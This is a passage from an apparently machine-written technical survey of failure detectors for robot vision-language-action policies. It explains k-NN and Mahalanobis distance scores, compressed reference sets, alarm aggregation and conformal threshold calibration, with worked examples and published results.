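The value of $k$ controls how many stored frames must resemble the current one before the monitor accepts it. In a simplified example, the embedding is a single number, the cup's tilt. The reference set holds six ordinary frames at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and one stray frame at 3.0 from a demonstration in which the operator let the cup tip and then rescued it. During deployment, the monitor receives a frame of an upright cup at 0.25 and, later, one of a cup about to fall at 3.1.

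| Current state | Nearest neighbour ($k=1$) | 5th neighbour | Mean of 5 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright cup, 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Falling cup, 3.1 | 0.10 | 2.90 | 2.22 |

Each ordinary reference frame lies 0.1 from its nearest neighbour and 0.3 to 0.5 from its fifth-nearest, so reasonable thresholds would be 0.2 for $k=1$ and 0.6 for $k=5$. With $k=1$ the monitor accepts the falling cup because one stored frame looks just like it, but with $k=5$ it raises an alarm because the fifth-nearest frame is more than 0.6 away.

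This protection is weaker for robot data because an odd moment in a demonstration usually lasts for several frames. If the cup tipped for half a second and the computer logged ten frames per second, the reference set contains five nearly identical stray frames, and the monitor accepts the falling cup even at $k=5$. So $k$ should exceed the number of frames that one odd moment can contribute, or the program can count at most one neighbour from each demonstration.

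A large $k$ gives normal frames high scores in brief phases. If closing the gripper takes 3 frames in each of 15 demonstrations, the reference set holds 45 such frames. At $k=50$, some of the neighbours must come from other phases, so every normal grasp gets a high score.

*SAFE* tried $k$ = 1, 5 and 10 and kept the value that best separated successes from failures on the tasks used for tuning. An engineer who has no failed rollouts cannot do this and has to choose $k$ using arguments like the ones above, or by comparing the false alarms each value raises in successful runs.

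### The link to density

The $k$-NN distance is also a rough estimate of how densely normal behaviour fills the space around an embedding. Draw a ball around $e$ that just reaches its $k$-th neighbour. The ball contains $k$ of the $N$ reference embeddings, so $k/N$ estimates the probability that a normal embedding falls inside it. If the density $p$ is roughly constant within the ball, that probability also equals $p(e)$ times the ball's volume $V_k(e)$. Setting the two equal gives

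$$\hat p(e) = \frac{k}{N\,V_k(e)}, \qquad V_k(e) = c_d\, r_k(e)^d,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $c_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (2 in one dimension, $\pi$ in two). Once $k$ and $N$ are fixed, a larger distance always means a lower estimated density. Ranking embeddings by $r_k$ is therefore the same as ranking them by how improbable they are.

In the tilt example, $N$ is 7 and the "ball" is an interval of length $2r_k$. At $k=5$, the estimated density is $5/(7 \times 0.5) = 1.43$ for the upright cup and $5/(7 \times 5.8) = 0.12$ for the falling one, about twelve times lower. At $k=1$, the estimates are 1.43 and 0.71, so the falling cup looks only half as common as the upright one.

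The Mahalanobis score gives the same ranking by improbability only if the data are Gaussian. In the two-phase case from the previous section, with clumps around $-3$ and $+3$, the pooled Gaussian scored the empty point at 0 as perfectly normal. That point is about 2 from the nearest stored embedding, whereas an ordinary embedding has many neighbours within a few tenths. The k-NN score therefore rates the empty point as very unusual, and the engineer doesn't need to know how many clumps there are.

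Sun and colleagues also prove that thresholding $r_k$ gives the same decisions as the optimal (Bayes) classifier that uses the estimated density. The proof assumes that unfamiliar embeddings are equally likely to appear anywhere the density of familiar ones falls below some cutoff. This is a sensible default when nothing is known about the anomalies, but it fits robots less well, since in *SAFE*'s plots of one VLA the failures gather in a particular region.

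### What many dimensions cost

The density estimate is good when the ball is small and contains many points, and these two demands conflict. Sun and colleagues quote a bound in which the expected error has two parts. For embeddings of $m$ numbers that have been scaled to length 1, which lie on a surface of $m-1$ dimensions, the parts are

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/(m-1)} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}}.$$

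The first part of the error comes from treating the density as constant across a ball that is too wide. The second is counting noise, which a larger $k$ reduces. With $N = 100{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the first part is 0.01 on a two-dimensional surface. For an embedding of 1,024 numbers it is 0.99, and halving it would take $2^{1023}$ times as much data.

This bound is probably too pessimistic about how well the method works on neural networks, because embeddings tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer itself, and because an alarm only has to rank inputs correctly, not estimate their density accurately. The bound is still a good reason not to treat a k-NN distance as a calibrated probability.

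A second drawback, easier to see in a monitor, is that Euclidean neighbour distances give every direction the same weight per unit, so directions with large variance dominate. Suppose the embedding contains the tilt axis, with a standard deviation of 0.5, plus 100 directions with a standard deviation of 2 that encode object positions on the table. The squared distance between two normal embeddings is then typically about $2 \times 100 \times 4 = 800$. A tilt of 2 adds 4 to that, while variation among normal embeddings changes it by more than 50. The same tilt adds 16 to $M^2$, whose normal standard deviation is about 14. This failure is therefore barely detectable with the Mahalanobis score, and the k-NN score has almost no chance of detecting it.

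One remedy is to divide each principal coordinate by its standard deviation before searching for neighbours. This combines the scaling of the Mahalanobis score with the local search of k-NN. However, directions with almost no variance become a problem again, so the engineer again has to choose a regularisation constant.

### What the image experiments found

Most of the evidence for preferring the nearest-neighbour score to the Gaussian one comes from tests by Sun and colleagues. They first ran a statistical test of normality on the embeddings of each image class, which rejected the Gaussian assumption. They then compared the two scores on the same networks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images.

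For a network trained on ten categories of small photographs, the k-NN score wrongly accepted 29% of unfamiliar images on average and the Mahalanobis score 38%. The Mahalanobis score was better on three of the five sets of unfamiliar images. Its average was worse because of the other two sets, where it accepted 68% and 84% of the images, compared with 19% and 48% for k-NN. A monitor designer might well care more about avoiding such high error rates than about the average.

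The second test used a network trained on a thousand categories and more than a million photographs. The Mahalanobis score accepted 87% of the unfamiliar images, which makes it nearly useless, and k-NN accepted 55%. ODIN, an older method that uses the classifier's confidence instead of distances, accepted 56%. Both distance scores improved substantially when Sun and colleagues retrained the network with a contrastive objective, which pulls embeddings of the same class together. The k-NN score then accepted 38% and the Mahalanobis score 63%. Training a policy to imitate an operator's actions includes no such step, so the figures from before retraining are probably the better guide for robots.

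Three of their findings about the settings matter for anyone building a monitor.

- **Length.** Dividing embeddings by their length lowered the share of wrongly accepted images by 61 percentage points. Familiar images had longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, so without this step even two familiar embeddings could be far apart. Whether robot embeddings behave the same way is something to check on successful rollouts before copying the step.
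- **The best $k$ depends on the size of the reference set.** It was 1,000 for the full set of photographs, which is also the number of images per class, and 10 when they kept a random 1%. The density formula predicts this, since it depends on $k/N$.
- **Random subsampling cost almost nothing.** With 1% of the photographs, the share of wrongly accepted images went from 38.5% to 39.2%, and the time per image fell from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds.

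The last finding may not carry over to robot tasks. The full set had 1,000 photographs of each class, so a random 1% still contained about ten of each. The phases of a robot task are much less balanced. If a reference set has 1,000 frames and only 10 show the gripper closing, a random 1% will include none of those 10 about 90% of the time, and the monitor will then treat each normal grasp as an anomaly.

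### Compressed reference sets

Storing and searching every frame takes more memory and computation as the data grow, so several methods use a smaller reference set, differing in what they discard.

The version that appears most often in VLA studies combines PCA with k-means clustering. *SAFE* and Park and colleagues credit it to *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), a study of fleets of robots that share one policy. The program compresses the reference embeddings with PCA and groups them into $K$ clusters. It keeps only the cluster centres $c_1,\dots,c_K$. With $P$ for the projection, the score is the distance to the nearest centre:

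$$s(e) = \min_{j}\,\lVert P(e) - c_j \rVert.$$

PCA drops the narrow directions, where the tilted cup would show up. Clustering also drops the spread of each group. If one cluster covers the many ways of reaching for the cup and another covers holding it still, a deviation of 0.8 may be normal in the first and anomalous in the second, but it gets the same score in both. Clustering also tends to represent rare moments poorly, because k-means places centres to minimise the total squared distance over all frames, and ten grasp frames contribute little to that total. *PaAno* (2026), a time-series anomaly detector, shrinks its reference set in the same way on the grounds that the centres still cover the original set, which is true for common patterns but less certain for brief ones.

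Storing cluster centres instead of individual neighbours saves memory. Podolinsky and colleagues report that centres took 1.6 megabytes and stored neighbours about 3 gigabytes. But the number of centres can be very small. *SAFE* searched over 16, 32 and 64 clusters for a reference set covering seven simulated tasks, so even 64 clusters leave about nine per task to cover reaching, grasping, carrying and placing. A poor result for this score may reflect the compression more than the use of distances.

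Coreset selection keeps a subset of the actual embeddings and chooses them for coverage. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, developed the best-known version, PatchCore, to find defects in factory products. PatchCore cuts each image of a flawless product into patches and stores an embedding for each patch. This adds up quickly: *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) gives a figure of some 200,000 embeddings for a typical product with 200 to 300 images. From the full set $R$, PatchCore looks for the subset $C$ of a given size that makes the worst gap as small as possible:

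$$C^* = \arg\min_{C \subset R}\; \max_{z \in R}\; \min_{c \in C}\; \lVert z - c \rVert.$$

Finding the exact answer would take too much computation for large sets, so the program works greedily, repeatedly adding the stored embedding farthest from those it has already kept. To save time, it measures these distances after randomly projecting the embeddings to fewer dimensions.

Greedy selection bounds the error in the score. If every original embedding lies within $\varepsilon$ of a kept one, the triangle inequality implies that the nearest-neighbour distance to the coreset is at least the distance to the full set and at most $\varepsilon$ more. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a true score of 0.5 comes out between 0.5 and 0.7. *LUMIN* (2026) notes that random selection has no such bound, although it takes much less computation because it needs no distances. The bound would be useful for monitoring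 a short grasp phase, since the greedy rule picks up isolated groups early.

Greedy coreset selection picks up stray frames early because it repeatedly adds the frame farthest from those already chosen. In the tilt example, a greedy coreset of two that starts from the frame at 0 takes the stray frame at 3.0 next. The falling cup at 3.1 then scores 0.1 and the upright cup at 0.25 scores 0.25, so the falling cup looks more normal. A coreset also discards frequency, since a moment that occurred once and a moment that occurred a thousand times can each end up as a single point. The formula $k/(NV)$ therefore no longer estimates a density, and raising $k$ is a less reliable fix because the next neighbours may belong to other phases.

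Roth and colleagues partly correct for this by multiplying the score by a factor that is close to 1 when the nearest stored embedding is far from other stored embeddings and smaller when it is close to many of them. But the factor never exceeds 1, so it cannot raise the falling cup's score of 0.1 above a threshold of 0.2. For robot data, removing bad frames before selecting the coreset seems safer than correcting for them afterwards.

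### The contrastive version in VLA studies

Several recent comparisons of failure detectors for VLAs list "Mahalanobis", "k-NN" and "PCA-KMeans" among their baselines. In *SAFE*, in the study by Park and colleagues and in that of Podolinsky and colleagues, these names refer to a different kind of score. The program stores two sets of embeddings, $E_{\text{succ}}$ from successful rollouts and $E_{\text{fail}}$ from failed ones, and computes

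$$s_t = d(e_t, E_{\text{succ}}) - d(e_t, E_{\text{fail}}),$$

where $d$ is any of the distances above. The contrastive distance score is high when the robot's state is far from past successes and close to past failures. Park and colleagues state openly that standard detectors use only successes and that they added the failures so that the baselines would have the same information as their own method. That is a fair way to compare methods that all have failure data. It is a poor way to find out how well a monitor works without any.

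Some invented distances show how far apart the two scores can be.

| State | Distance to successes | Distance to failures | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal grasp | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Cup slips, as in stored failures | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Arm hits a shelf, unlike any stored failure | 6.0 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| New tablecloth, task succeeds | 5.0 | 5.2 | −0.2 |

A monitor that uses only successes, with a threshold of 1.5, raises an alarm for the slip, the shelf collision and the tablecloth. The contrastive monitor, with a threshold of 0.5, raises one only for the slip, so it avoids the false alarm on the tablecloth but misses the collision. Which monitor does better depends on whether the test contains mostly familiar failures, new failures or harmless novelty.

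The density link explains why. A large distance stands in for a low density, so the difference between two distances stands in for the ratio between the density of failures and the density of successes. Thresholding such a ratio is classification. With squared Mahalanobis distances and one covariance matrix for both sets, the quadratic terms cancel, as they did for the image classes of Lee and colleagues, and the score becomes a linear classifier trained on labelled failures. (Park and colleagues fit a separate covariance to each set and do not square the distances, so theirs is not exactly linear.)

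The failure set also adds noise. In both *SAFE* and the study by Park and colleagues, $E_{\text{fail}}$ contains every step of a failed rollout, including the normal steps before anything went wrong. A robot that grasps a carrot properly and then drops it adds many embeddings of a proper grasp to the failure set. During the next proper grasp, both distances are small and their difference is close to zero. Without those embeddings, the difference would be clearly negative. When Park and colleagues relabelled the steps before each mistake as successes, the success and failure embeddings separated much more clearly in a two-dimensional plot. A policy that succeeds in 84% of its rollouts, as π0 did in their tests, also leaves few failures to store. Neighbour distances are larger in a sparser set, so the balance between the two terms shifts with the policy's success rate.

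Tuning also uses failure data. Podolinsky and colleagues ran 26 configurations of these baselines and picked the best for each setting on validation rollouts that included failures, so an engineer with only successful rollouts could not have chosen the same way.

Park and colleagues were comparing contrastive scores when they found that nearest neighbours beat the Mahalanobis distance with OpenVLA, as described in the previous section. With π0 on the same benchmark, the Mahalanobis distance did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 against 0.58 for nearest neighbours. Neither result shows which distance works better when the reference set holds only normal behaviour, as in the experiments by Agia and by Seligmann and their colleagues.

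## How is a distance turned into an alarm?

The monitor computes a new distance score at every query, but an operator needs a single decision on whether to stop the robot. The monitor therefore combines the scores so far into one signal and compares it with a threshold.

### Combining the scores

The simplest signal is the latest score, $s_t$. A running sum adds up every score since the start of the rollout, and a sliding window adds up only the latest $w$ scores:

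$$A_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} s_i, \qquad A_t^{\text{win}} = \sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} s_i.$$

Suppose a normal attempt by the cup robot takes 40 queries, with scores near 2 throughout, and the thresholds are 4 for the latest score, 15 for a window of five and 90 for the running sum.

| Rollout | Latest score | Window of five | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, but glare raises one score to 5 | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
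| Cup slips at query 20, and scores stay at 6 | Query 20 | Query 21 | Query 28 |
| Arm jitters and fails, every score is 2.6 | Missed | Missed | Query 35 |
| Robot stalls, scores stay at 2 until time-out | Missed | Missed | Query 45 |

An alarm based on the latest score is the fastest, but one bad camera frame can trigger it. The running sum isn't thrown off by a single bad frame, such as one with glare, but it responds slowly to a real failure, such as a slip. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses the running sum because it also detects rollouts whose scores are slightly high throughout, or high more often than usual.

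The last row shows a weakness of the running sum. The robot's scores are ordinary, and the alarm goes off only because the rollout has lasted too long. A successful rollout that took 45 queries would trigger it too. Römer and colleagues found that running sums did much better on tasks where failed rollouts lasted far longer than successful ones, and concluded that running sums detect failures mainly by their length. That is still useful for catching a stalled robot, but a timer would do it with less computation.

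Römer and colleagues prefer the sliding window. In their tests, alarms based on the latest score alone went off in most successful rollouts, and a window removed many of these false alarms while delaying detection only slightly. The best window length was 40 queries for the distance to the nearest cluster centre and 1 for a learned novelty score. Rollouts on two of their five tasks never lasted longer than 38 queries, so a window of 40 was a running sum there. They picked the lengths by performance on test rollouts that included failures. An engineer without failure data has to choose by how harmful each kind of error would be. Römer and colleagues suggest short windows for surgical assistance, where a late alarm is dangerous, and longer ones for warehouses, where a person has to check every false alarm.

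### Scoring the calibration rollouts

With a constant threshold, a rollout triggers an alarm if and only if the signal's highest value reaches the threshold. Calibration therefore needs only this maximum from each successful rollout. If the signal is a running sum of distances, its maximum is its final value, because distances are never negative.

These maxima are misleading if the calibration rollouts are also in the reference set. Each embedding is then its own nearest neighbour, at distance 0. Removing only that embedding helps little, because the set still contains the almost identical frame recorded just before it.

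The Mahalanobis score has the same problem, though less obviously. The average $M^2$ over the embeddings used to fit the Gaussian always equals the number of dimensions $d$, whatever the data, and new embeddings score higher. For example, with 500 independent Gaussian embeddings of 128 numbers each, the average is 128 for the fitted embeddings and about 173 for new ones. A threshold based on the fitted embeddings would be far too low, and normal rollouts would trigger alarms.

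Agia and colleagues used the same 50 successful rollouts per simulated task as reference set and calibration set. Their appendix avoids the problem with a leave-trajectory-out procedure:

1. Remove one rollout, with all its embeddings, from the set of 50.
2. Fit the mean and covariance to the embeddings of the other 49.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of every embedding in the removed rollout, and add the distances up.
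4. Put the rollout back and repeat for each of the others, which gives 50 totals.
5. Set the threshold at the $1-\delta$ quantile of the totals, where $\delta$ is the acceptable false alarm rate.

At run time the monitor uses all 50 rollouts as its reference set. The procedure is simpler with a k-NN score because the program only has to skip neighbours from the same rollout.

Calibration compares each rollout with 49 others, while deployment compares a new rollout with all 50, which probably makes the threshold slightly too high, if anything. The proof in the same paper concerns an action-consistency score that uses no reference set, so it does not strictly cover the distance scores. An engineer with enough rollouts can avoid the mismatch in comparison counts by using one group as the reference set and another for calibration.

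The calibration rollouts also define what counts as normal. Agia and colleagues removed successes with jerky motion, and they warn against including rollouts in which the robot closes the box but damages its lids, because the monitor may then fail to raise an alarm the next time this happens. However, if a policy often succeeds with jerky motion, removing those successes will lead to more false alarms than the calibration predicts.

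### Whole episodes and conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns the episode maxima into a threshold through a ranking argument. Take $n$ successful calibration rollouts and one new successful rollout. Assume that they are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they occurred carries no information. The new rollout's maximum is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. It is the largest with probability $1/(n+1)$, and one of the two largest with probability $2/(n+1)$. To keep the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest calibration maximum, with

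$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 10 calibration rollouts, the highest available threshold is the largest of the ten maxima. A new successful rollout exceeds it with probability 1/11, or about 9%. Doubling that threshold would probably lower the rate, but the ten rollouts don't show by how much. A 5% rate requires $1/(n+1) \le 0.05$, so at least 19 rollouts, and a 1% rate requires 99. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful rollouts per task, the minimum for a 5% rate, and sets the threshold to the largest of their maxima.

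These minimums are easy to overlook because a standard quantile function returns a number however few rollouts it is given. Römer and colleagues calibrated their two real-robot tasks on 10 rollouts each and averaged their results over target rates from 1% to 10%. With 10 rollouts, their formula gives a finite threshold only for the 10% target. Rounding also matters with larger sets. For 50 rollouts and a 5% target, the formula selects the 49th smallest maximum, which gives a false alarm rate of 2/51, or 3.9%. The plain 95% quantile selects the 48th, which gives 5.9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector that models the objects in the scene, uses the plain quantile and describes its false alarm rate as approximate for this reason.

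When the number of rollouts is near the minimum, one odd rollout sets the threshold. Seligmann and colleagues used 20 rollouts and a 5% target, so the formula selected the largest of the 20 maxima. This is why their threshold was so sensitive to a single unusual success.

The promised false alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, as Agia and colleagues point out. A particular set can give a much higher rate. If the threshold is the largest of the maximum scores from 19 rollouts, the true rate is above 10% in about 14% of cases. With 99 rollouts and the same 5% target, that happens in only about 2.5% of cases. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reduces the role of luck by averaging thresholds computed on 32 random halves of the held-out successful rollouts.

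### Why a quantile of pooled frames is different

The operator cares about the share of rollouts with an alarm. Pooling the frames of all the successful rollouts and setting the threshold at, say, the 99.9th percentile of their scores controls the share of frames above the threshold instead. Twenty rollouts of 500 frames give 10,000 scores, but having that many scores doesn't solve this problem.

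If 0.1% of normal frames exceed the threshold and frames are independent, the probability that a successful 500-frame rollout raises at least one alarm is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39.$$

A 5% rate per rollout would require a rate per frame of about 0.01%, or one frame in 10,000.

But neighbouring frames look alike, so their scores are not independent and high scores come in runs. The average number of frames above the threshold is still 0.5 per rollout, but those frames are concentrated in fewer rollouts. If the runs last $L$ frames on average and start at random times, the probability of an alarm is roughly $1 - e^{-0.5/L}$.

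| Average run of high scores | Successful rollouts with an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 frame (independent) | 39% |
| 5 frames | 10% |
| 10 frames | 5% |
| Whole rollout (500 frames) | 0.1% |

The same frame-level threshold can therefore produce a good monitor or a useless one, depending on run length, which the pooled quantile does not measure. Counting alarms per rollout avoids this problem and gives a more realistic sample size, since the 10,000 frames come from only 20 rollouts.

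Correlation does not always keep the number of alarms low. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) monitored OpenVLA on five simulated household tasks with linear readouts of its activations. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with unaltered images. In those same runs, warnings were active on only 2.6% to 4.9% of steps, but they started 3.3 to 6.1 times per episode, depending on the readout and the layer. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images, but an operator would still have to deal with several interruptions per attempt. Mahato and Ren call their percentile threshold "a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee".

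### Thresholds that change during the task

A constant threshold has to be high enough for the part of the task where normal scores are highest. Suppose normal scores average 2 while the arm reaches for the cup. While the gripper closes, they average 4 and occasionally exceed 5. A threshold of 5.5 avoids false alarms during the grasp, but it lets a score of 3 pass during the reach, where 3 is very unusual.

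Functional conformal prediction replaces the constant with a threshold for each timestep. Xu and colleagues split the successful calibration rollouts into two groups. From the first group they compute the mean score $\mu_t$ at each timestep and a scale $b_t$ for the normal variation there. The scale is either the same at every step or the largest deviation from the mean in the first group, after they set aside the most extreme rollouts. Each rollout $j$ in the second group then gives one number, its largest scaled excess over the mean:

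$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(j)} - \mu_t}{b_t}.$$

The alarm threshold at time $t$ is $\mu_t + h\,b_t$, where $h$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of these numbers and is the same at every time step. If $b_t$ is 0.2 during the reach and 1 during the grasp, and $h$ is 1.5, the thresholds are 2.3 and 5.5. The score of 3 during the reach now raises an alarm.

Each rollout contributes a single $D_j$, so the ranking argument for episode maxima applies again, but only the second group counts towards the minimum of 19. In simulation, Xu and colleagues had hundreds of rollouts in that group for one type of policy and 70 to 90 for another. On the real robot, they had 12 to 23. With 13 rollouts, the lowest rate the argument supports is 1/14, or about 7%, which is above their nominal rate of 5%.

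The band can raise alarms much earlier than a constant threshold. Xu and colleagues applied both to the action-consistency score of Agia and colleagues. On the task of putting a square on a peg, where successful rollouts took 151 steps on average, the constant threshold on the running sum detected failures after 352 steps and the band after 119. The band detected failures earlier in all eight settings they tried, but it improved weighted accuracy (TPR and TNR weighted by how often the policy succeeds) in only five.

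Bands have a cost of their own, since they compare step 50 of a new rollout with step 50 of the calibration rollouts. This makes sense only if the robot is doing roughly the same thing at step 50 each time. Successful rollouts on a tool-hanging task averaged 480 steps with a standard deviation of 88, so a slightly slow robot could still be carrying a part when the band expects it to be hanging one up. Calibration rollouts that end early also leave few scores for estimating the late part of the band. Engineers can run every rollout to the same time limit, which fixes the end but not the timing in the middle. (Indexing the reference set by phase is a different change, since it alters the distance itself and not the threshold.)

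Römer and colleagues compared three thresholds for a detector that raises an alarm only when both a learned novelty score and a measure of action uncertainty are high. They found the third threshold in the table best overall, but it treats each timestep separately and so has no guarantee for the whole rollout.

| Threshold | TPR | TNR | Detection time (share of time limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from episode maxima | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
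| Functional conformal band | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Separate limit at each timestep | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The separate limits catch more failures, and sooner, but raise false alarms in 35% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues also found that both time-varying thresholds raised more false alarms than the constant one when the robot did subtasks in a different order or at a different pace.

Even the two conformal thresholds raised false alarms in 13% and 16% of successful rollouts, above the target of 1% to 10%. Most of the test rollouts had altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size, which the conformal guarantee does not cover. Römer and colleagues also trained the novelty score on the same rollouts they used for calibration, and suggest that using separate sets might lower the rate.

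### What the guarantee covers

A conformal threshold limits how often the monitor raises an alarm during a new successful rollout that resembles the calibration rollouts. This guarantee holds for any score. If the score were a random number unrelated to the robot, a threshold set for 5% false alarms would still keep to that rate, but it would catch only about 5% of failures. The guarantee therefore does not limit missed failures, and only tests on failed rollouts can show whether the distance is informative.

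Agia and colleagues argue that with a low false alarm rate, any warnings are likely to be real failures, but this also depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose it fails in 2% of rollouts, and the monitor catches 80% of those failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successes. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 16 alarms are correct and 49 are false, so about three-quarters of the alarms are false. As the policy improves, the false alarm rate has to fall for operators to keep trusting the monitor.

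The guarantee also weakens when conditions change. Xu and colleagues changed the starting conditions of real towel-folding and spill-wiping tasks, for example by crumpling the towel or using one of a new colour. With bands calibrated under the original conditions, some scores had a TNR close to zero. The successful rollouts under the new conditions were often slow or jerky, and they suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Recalibrating on successes from each new setting helped, but this requires knowing the setting and having several successful rollouts from it. In simulation, where the change was a bumped camera, the original bands held up well.

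*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour as reasons to recalibrate during long deployments. Park and colleagues calibrate on familiar tasks and apply the resulting band to new ones. They say exchangeability holds only approximately in this case, but defend the approach by noting that the scores of successful rollouts looked similar on familiar and new tasks.

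The false alarm rate of combined monitors has to be calculated separately. If either of two monitors can stop the robot and each has a 5% false alarm rate, the combined rate can reach 10%. If both have to agree, the combined rate stays at or below 5%, but the combination misses every failure that either monitor misses.

Engineers who have some failed rollouts can also limit missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues test candidate thresholds on both successful and failed rollouts. They accept a threshold only if false alarms and late or missing alarms are rare enough in the calibration set to make true rates above the chosen limits implausible. If no threshold passes, they don't set one. For a single threshold fixed in advance, showing with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 80% of failures in time takes at least 14 failed rollouts, all caught in time. Showing with the same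 confidence that the false alarm rate is below 5% takes at least 59 successful rollouts, all without an alarm. That is about three times the conformal minimum of 19, because the conformal method guarantees the 5% rate only on average over calibration sets.

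## Do large distances coincide with failure?

Two studies have tested distance scores on successful and failed rollouts of single-task policies. Both used the Mahalanobis score as a baseline for the team's own method. Teams usually tune baselines less than their own methods, and this probably affected some of the results below.

### Boxes of a new size

The older experiment is from 2024, and Agia's dissertation reprints its results. Agia and colleagues trained a small diffusion policy (a network that generates actions by removing noise step by step) for each task. In the box-closing task, two simulated mobile robots had 24 seconds to fold in the three lids of a box. The policy learned this from 50 scripted demonstrations. For the test, the team stretched the boxes unevenly, beyond the range of sizes in the demonstrations.

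They computed the Mahalanobis distance to 50 successful rollouts in three embedding spaces: the policy's own encoder, CLIP, and the image classifier ResNet. CLIP and ResNet had no robot training. The alarm went off when the running sum described in the previous section exceeded the 95th percentile of the totals for successful rollouts with familiar boxes. The bottom row of the table shows their own score, which measures how well successive action chunks agree.

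| Score | Familiar boxes: TPR | TNR | Detection time | Changed boxes: TPR | TNR | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy encoder | 0.25 | 0.98 | 16.3 s | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.6 s |
| CLIP | 1.00 | 0.95 | 15.7 s | 1.00 | 0.00 | 8.2 s |
| ResNet | 1.00 | 0.95 | 17.9 s | 1.00 | 0.00 | 15.5 s |
| Action consistency | 1.00 | 0.94 | 7.2 s | 0.99 | 0.93 | 14.7 s |

The policy still closed 41% of the changed boxes, and all three distance scores raised an alarm in every one of those successes. With the policy's own embeddings, the alarm came at 1.6 seconds, which is about the third query, since the policy replanned every 0.8 seconds. By then the running sum had passed a total that 95% of complete successful rollouts never reach. The robots had barely moved, so their behaviour can hardly have caused the alarm, but the box already had the wrong size.

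The experiment was set up to make this likely. The policy received point clouds (sets of 3D points) instead of camera images, because a box that is 5% larger may hardly look different in an image. CLIP and ResNet used images, and their alarms came later but still occurred in every successful run.

The three scores were only slightly better than a monitor that checks just the size of the box. If half of the rollouts had boxes of a changed size, which fits the overall success rate of 67%, a monitor that raised an alarm for exactly those rollouts would have had a TPR of 0.87, a TNR of 0.69 and an accuracy of 0.75. The score from the policy's encoder had a TPR of 0.94, a TNR of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.78, and the other two scores were very similar.

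The TNR of 0.00 may still be due more to the threshold, which was set using familiar boxes, than to the score. An ROC-AUC computed on the changed boxes alone would have shown whether failures scored higher than successes.

The results on familiar boxes look much better for CLIP and ResNet, but their alarms came 16 to 18 seconds into a task with a 24-second limit, while the action-consistency score took 7 seconds. A successful rollout can end as soon as the lids are closed, so the distance scores may have partly detected rollout length, as Römer and colleagues found for running sums.

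Distance worked better on another simulated task, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target of the same shape. The test again used blocks with altered proportions. Agia and colleagues write that the embedding score "performs strongly" there, although only their own score had a balanced accuracy above 90%. They conclude that unfamiliarity "happens to be correlated with failure" in this task. This is plausibly because the policy tends to fail by pushing the block onto the target in the wrong orientation and getting stuck there, whereas successful rollouts don't stay in such a position. Rollout length may have helped here too, but it can't fully explain the result, because every score compared was a running sum and the one based on the spread of the policy's actions did poorly.

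In a third simulated task, covering an object with a cloth, the policy usually failed by smoothly letting go of the cloth too early, and the action-consistency score caught only 12% of the failures. The published results leave out the embedding scores for this task, so it is unknown whether distance would have caught the failures that action consistency missed.

The team also tried nearest-neighbour scores with $k$ = 1, 5 and 10, using both cosine and Euclidean distances. They found the Mahalanobis distance the most stable but give no figures. In the box task, 50 rollouts of at most 30 queries each give at most 1,500 reference embeddings. The Mahalanobis distance uses a Gaussian fitted to all of them, while a nearest-neighbour distance depends on only a few, so one would expect the Mahalanobis distance to be more stable with a small reference set. This advantage may not carry over to larger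 sets. Adding the positions of the robots' grippers to the embedding made no difference.

### Six tasks with two arms

In the more recent study, *Rewind-IL*, Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a pair of real robot arms on six tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. The arms had to put a cup on a tray and move the tray, mark a page with a pencil and close the notebook, put a wrench in a box, put a hammer in a drawer, complete a task with a toolbox and a knife, and fold a towel.

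Each task had two policies. One was ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which outputs a single chunk of actions without random noise. The other kept ACT's encoder design but generated actions by flow matching.

The embedding was a 512-dimensional average of the encoder's outputs, which was then compressed with PCA. The Mahalanobis score used a single Gaussian, and the k-means score used the distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres. Zheng and colleagues compared both with their own action-consistency score, the mean squared difference between a new action chunk and the plan from one step earlier. For all three, the threshold was the 99.9th percentile of the frame scores from ten successful calibration rollouts. Each cell below gives the TPR, then the TNR.

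| Task | Mahalanobis, ACT | Mahalanobis, flow | k-means, ACT | k-means, flow | Consistency, ACT | Consistency, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1.00 / 0.69 | 1.00 / 0.63 | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
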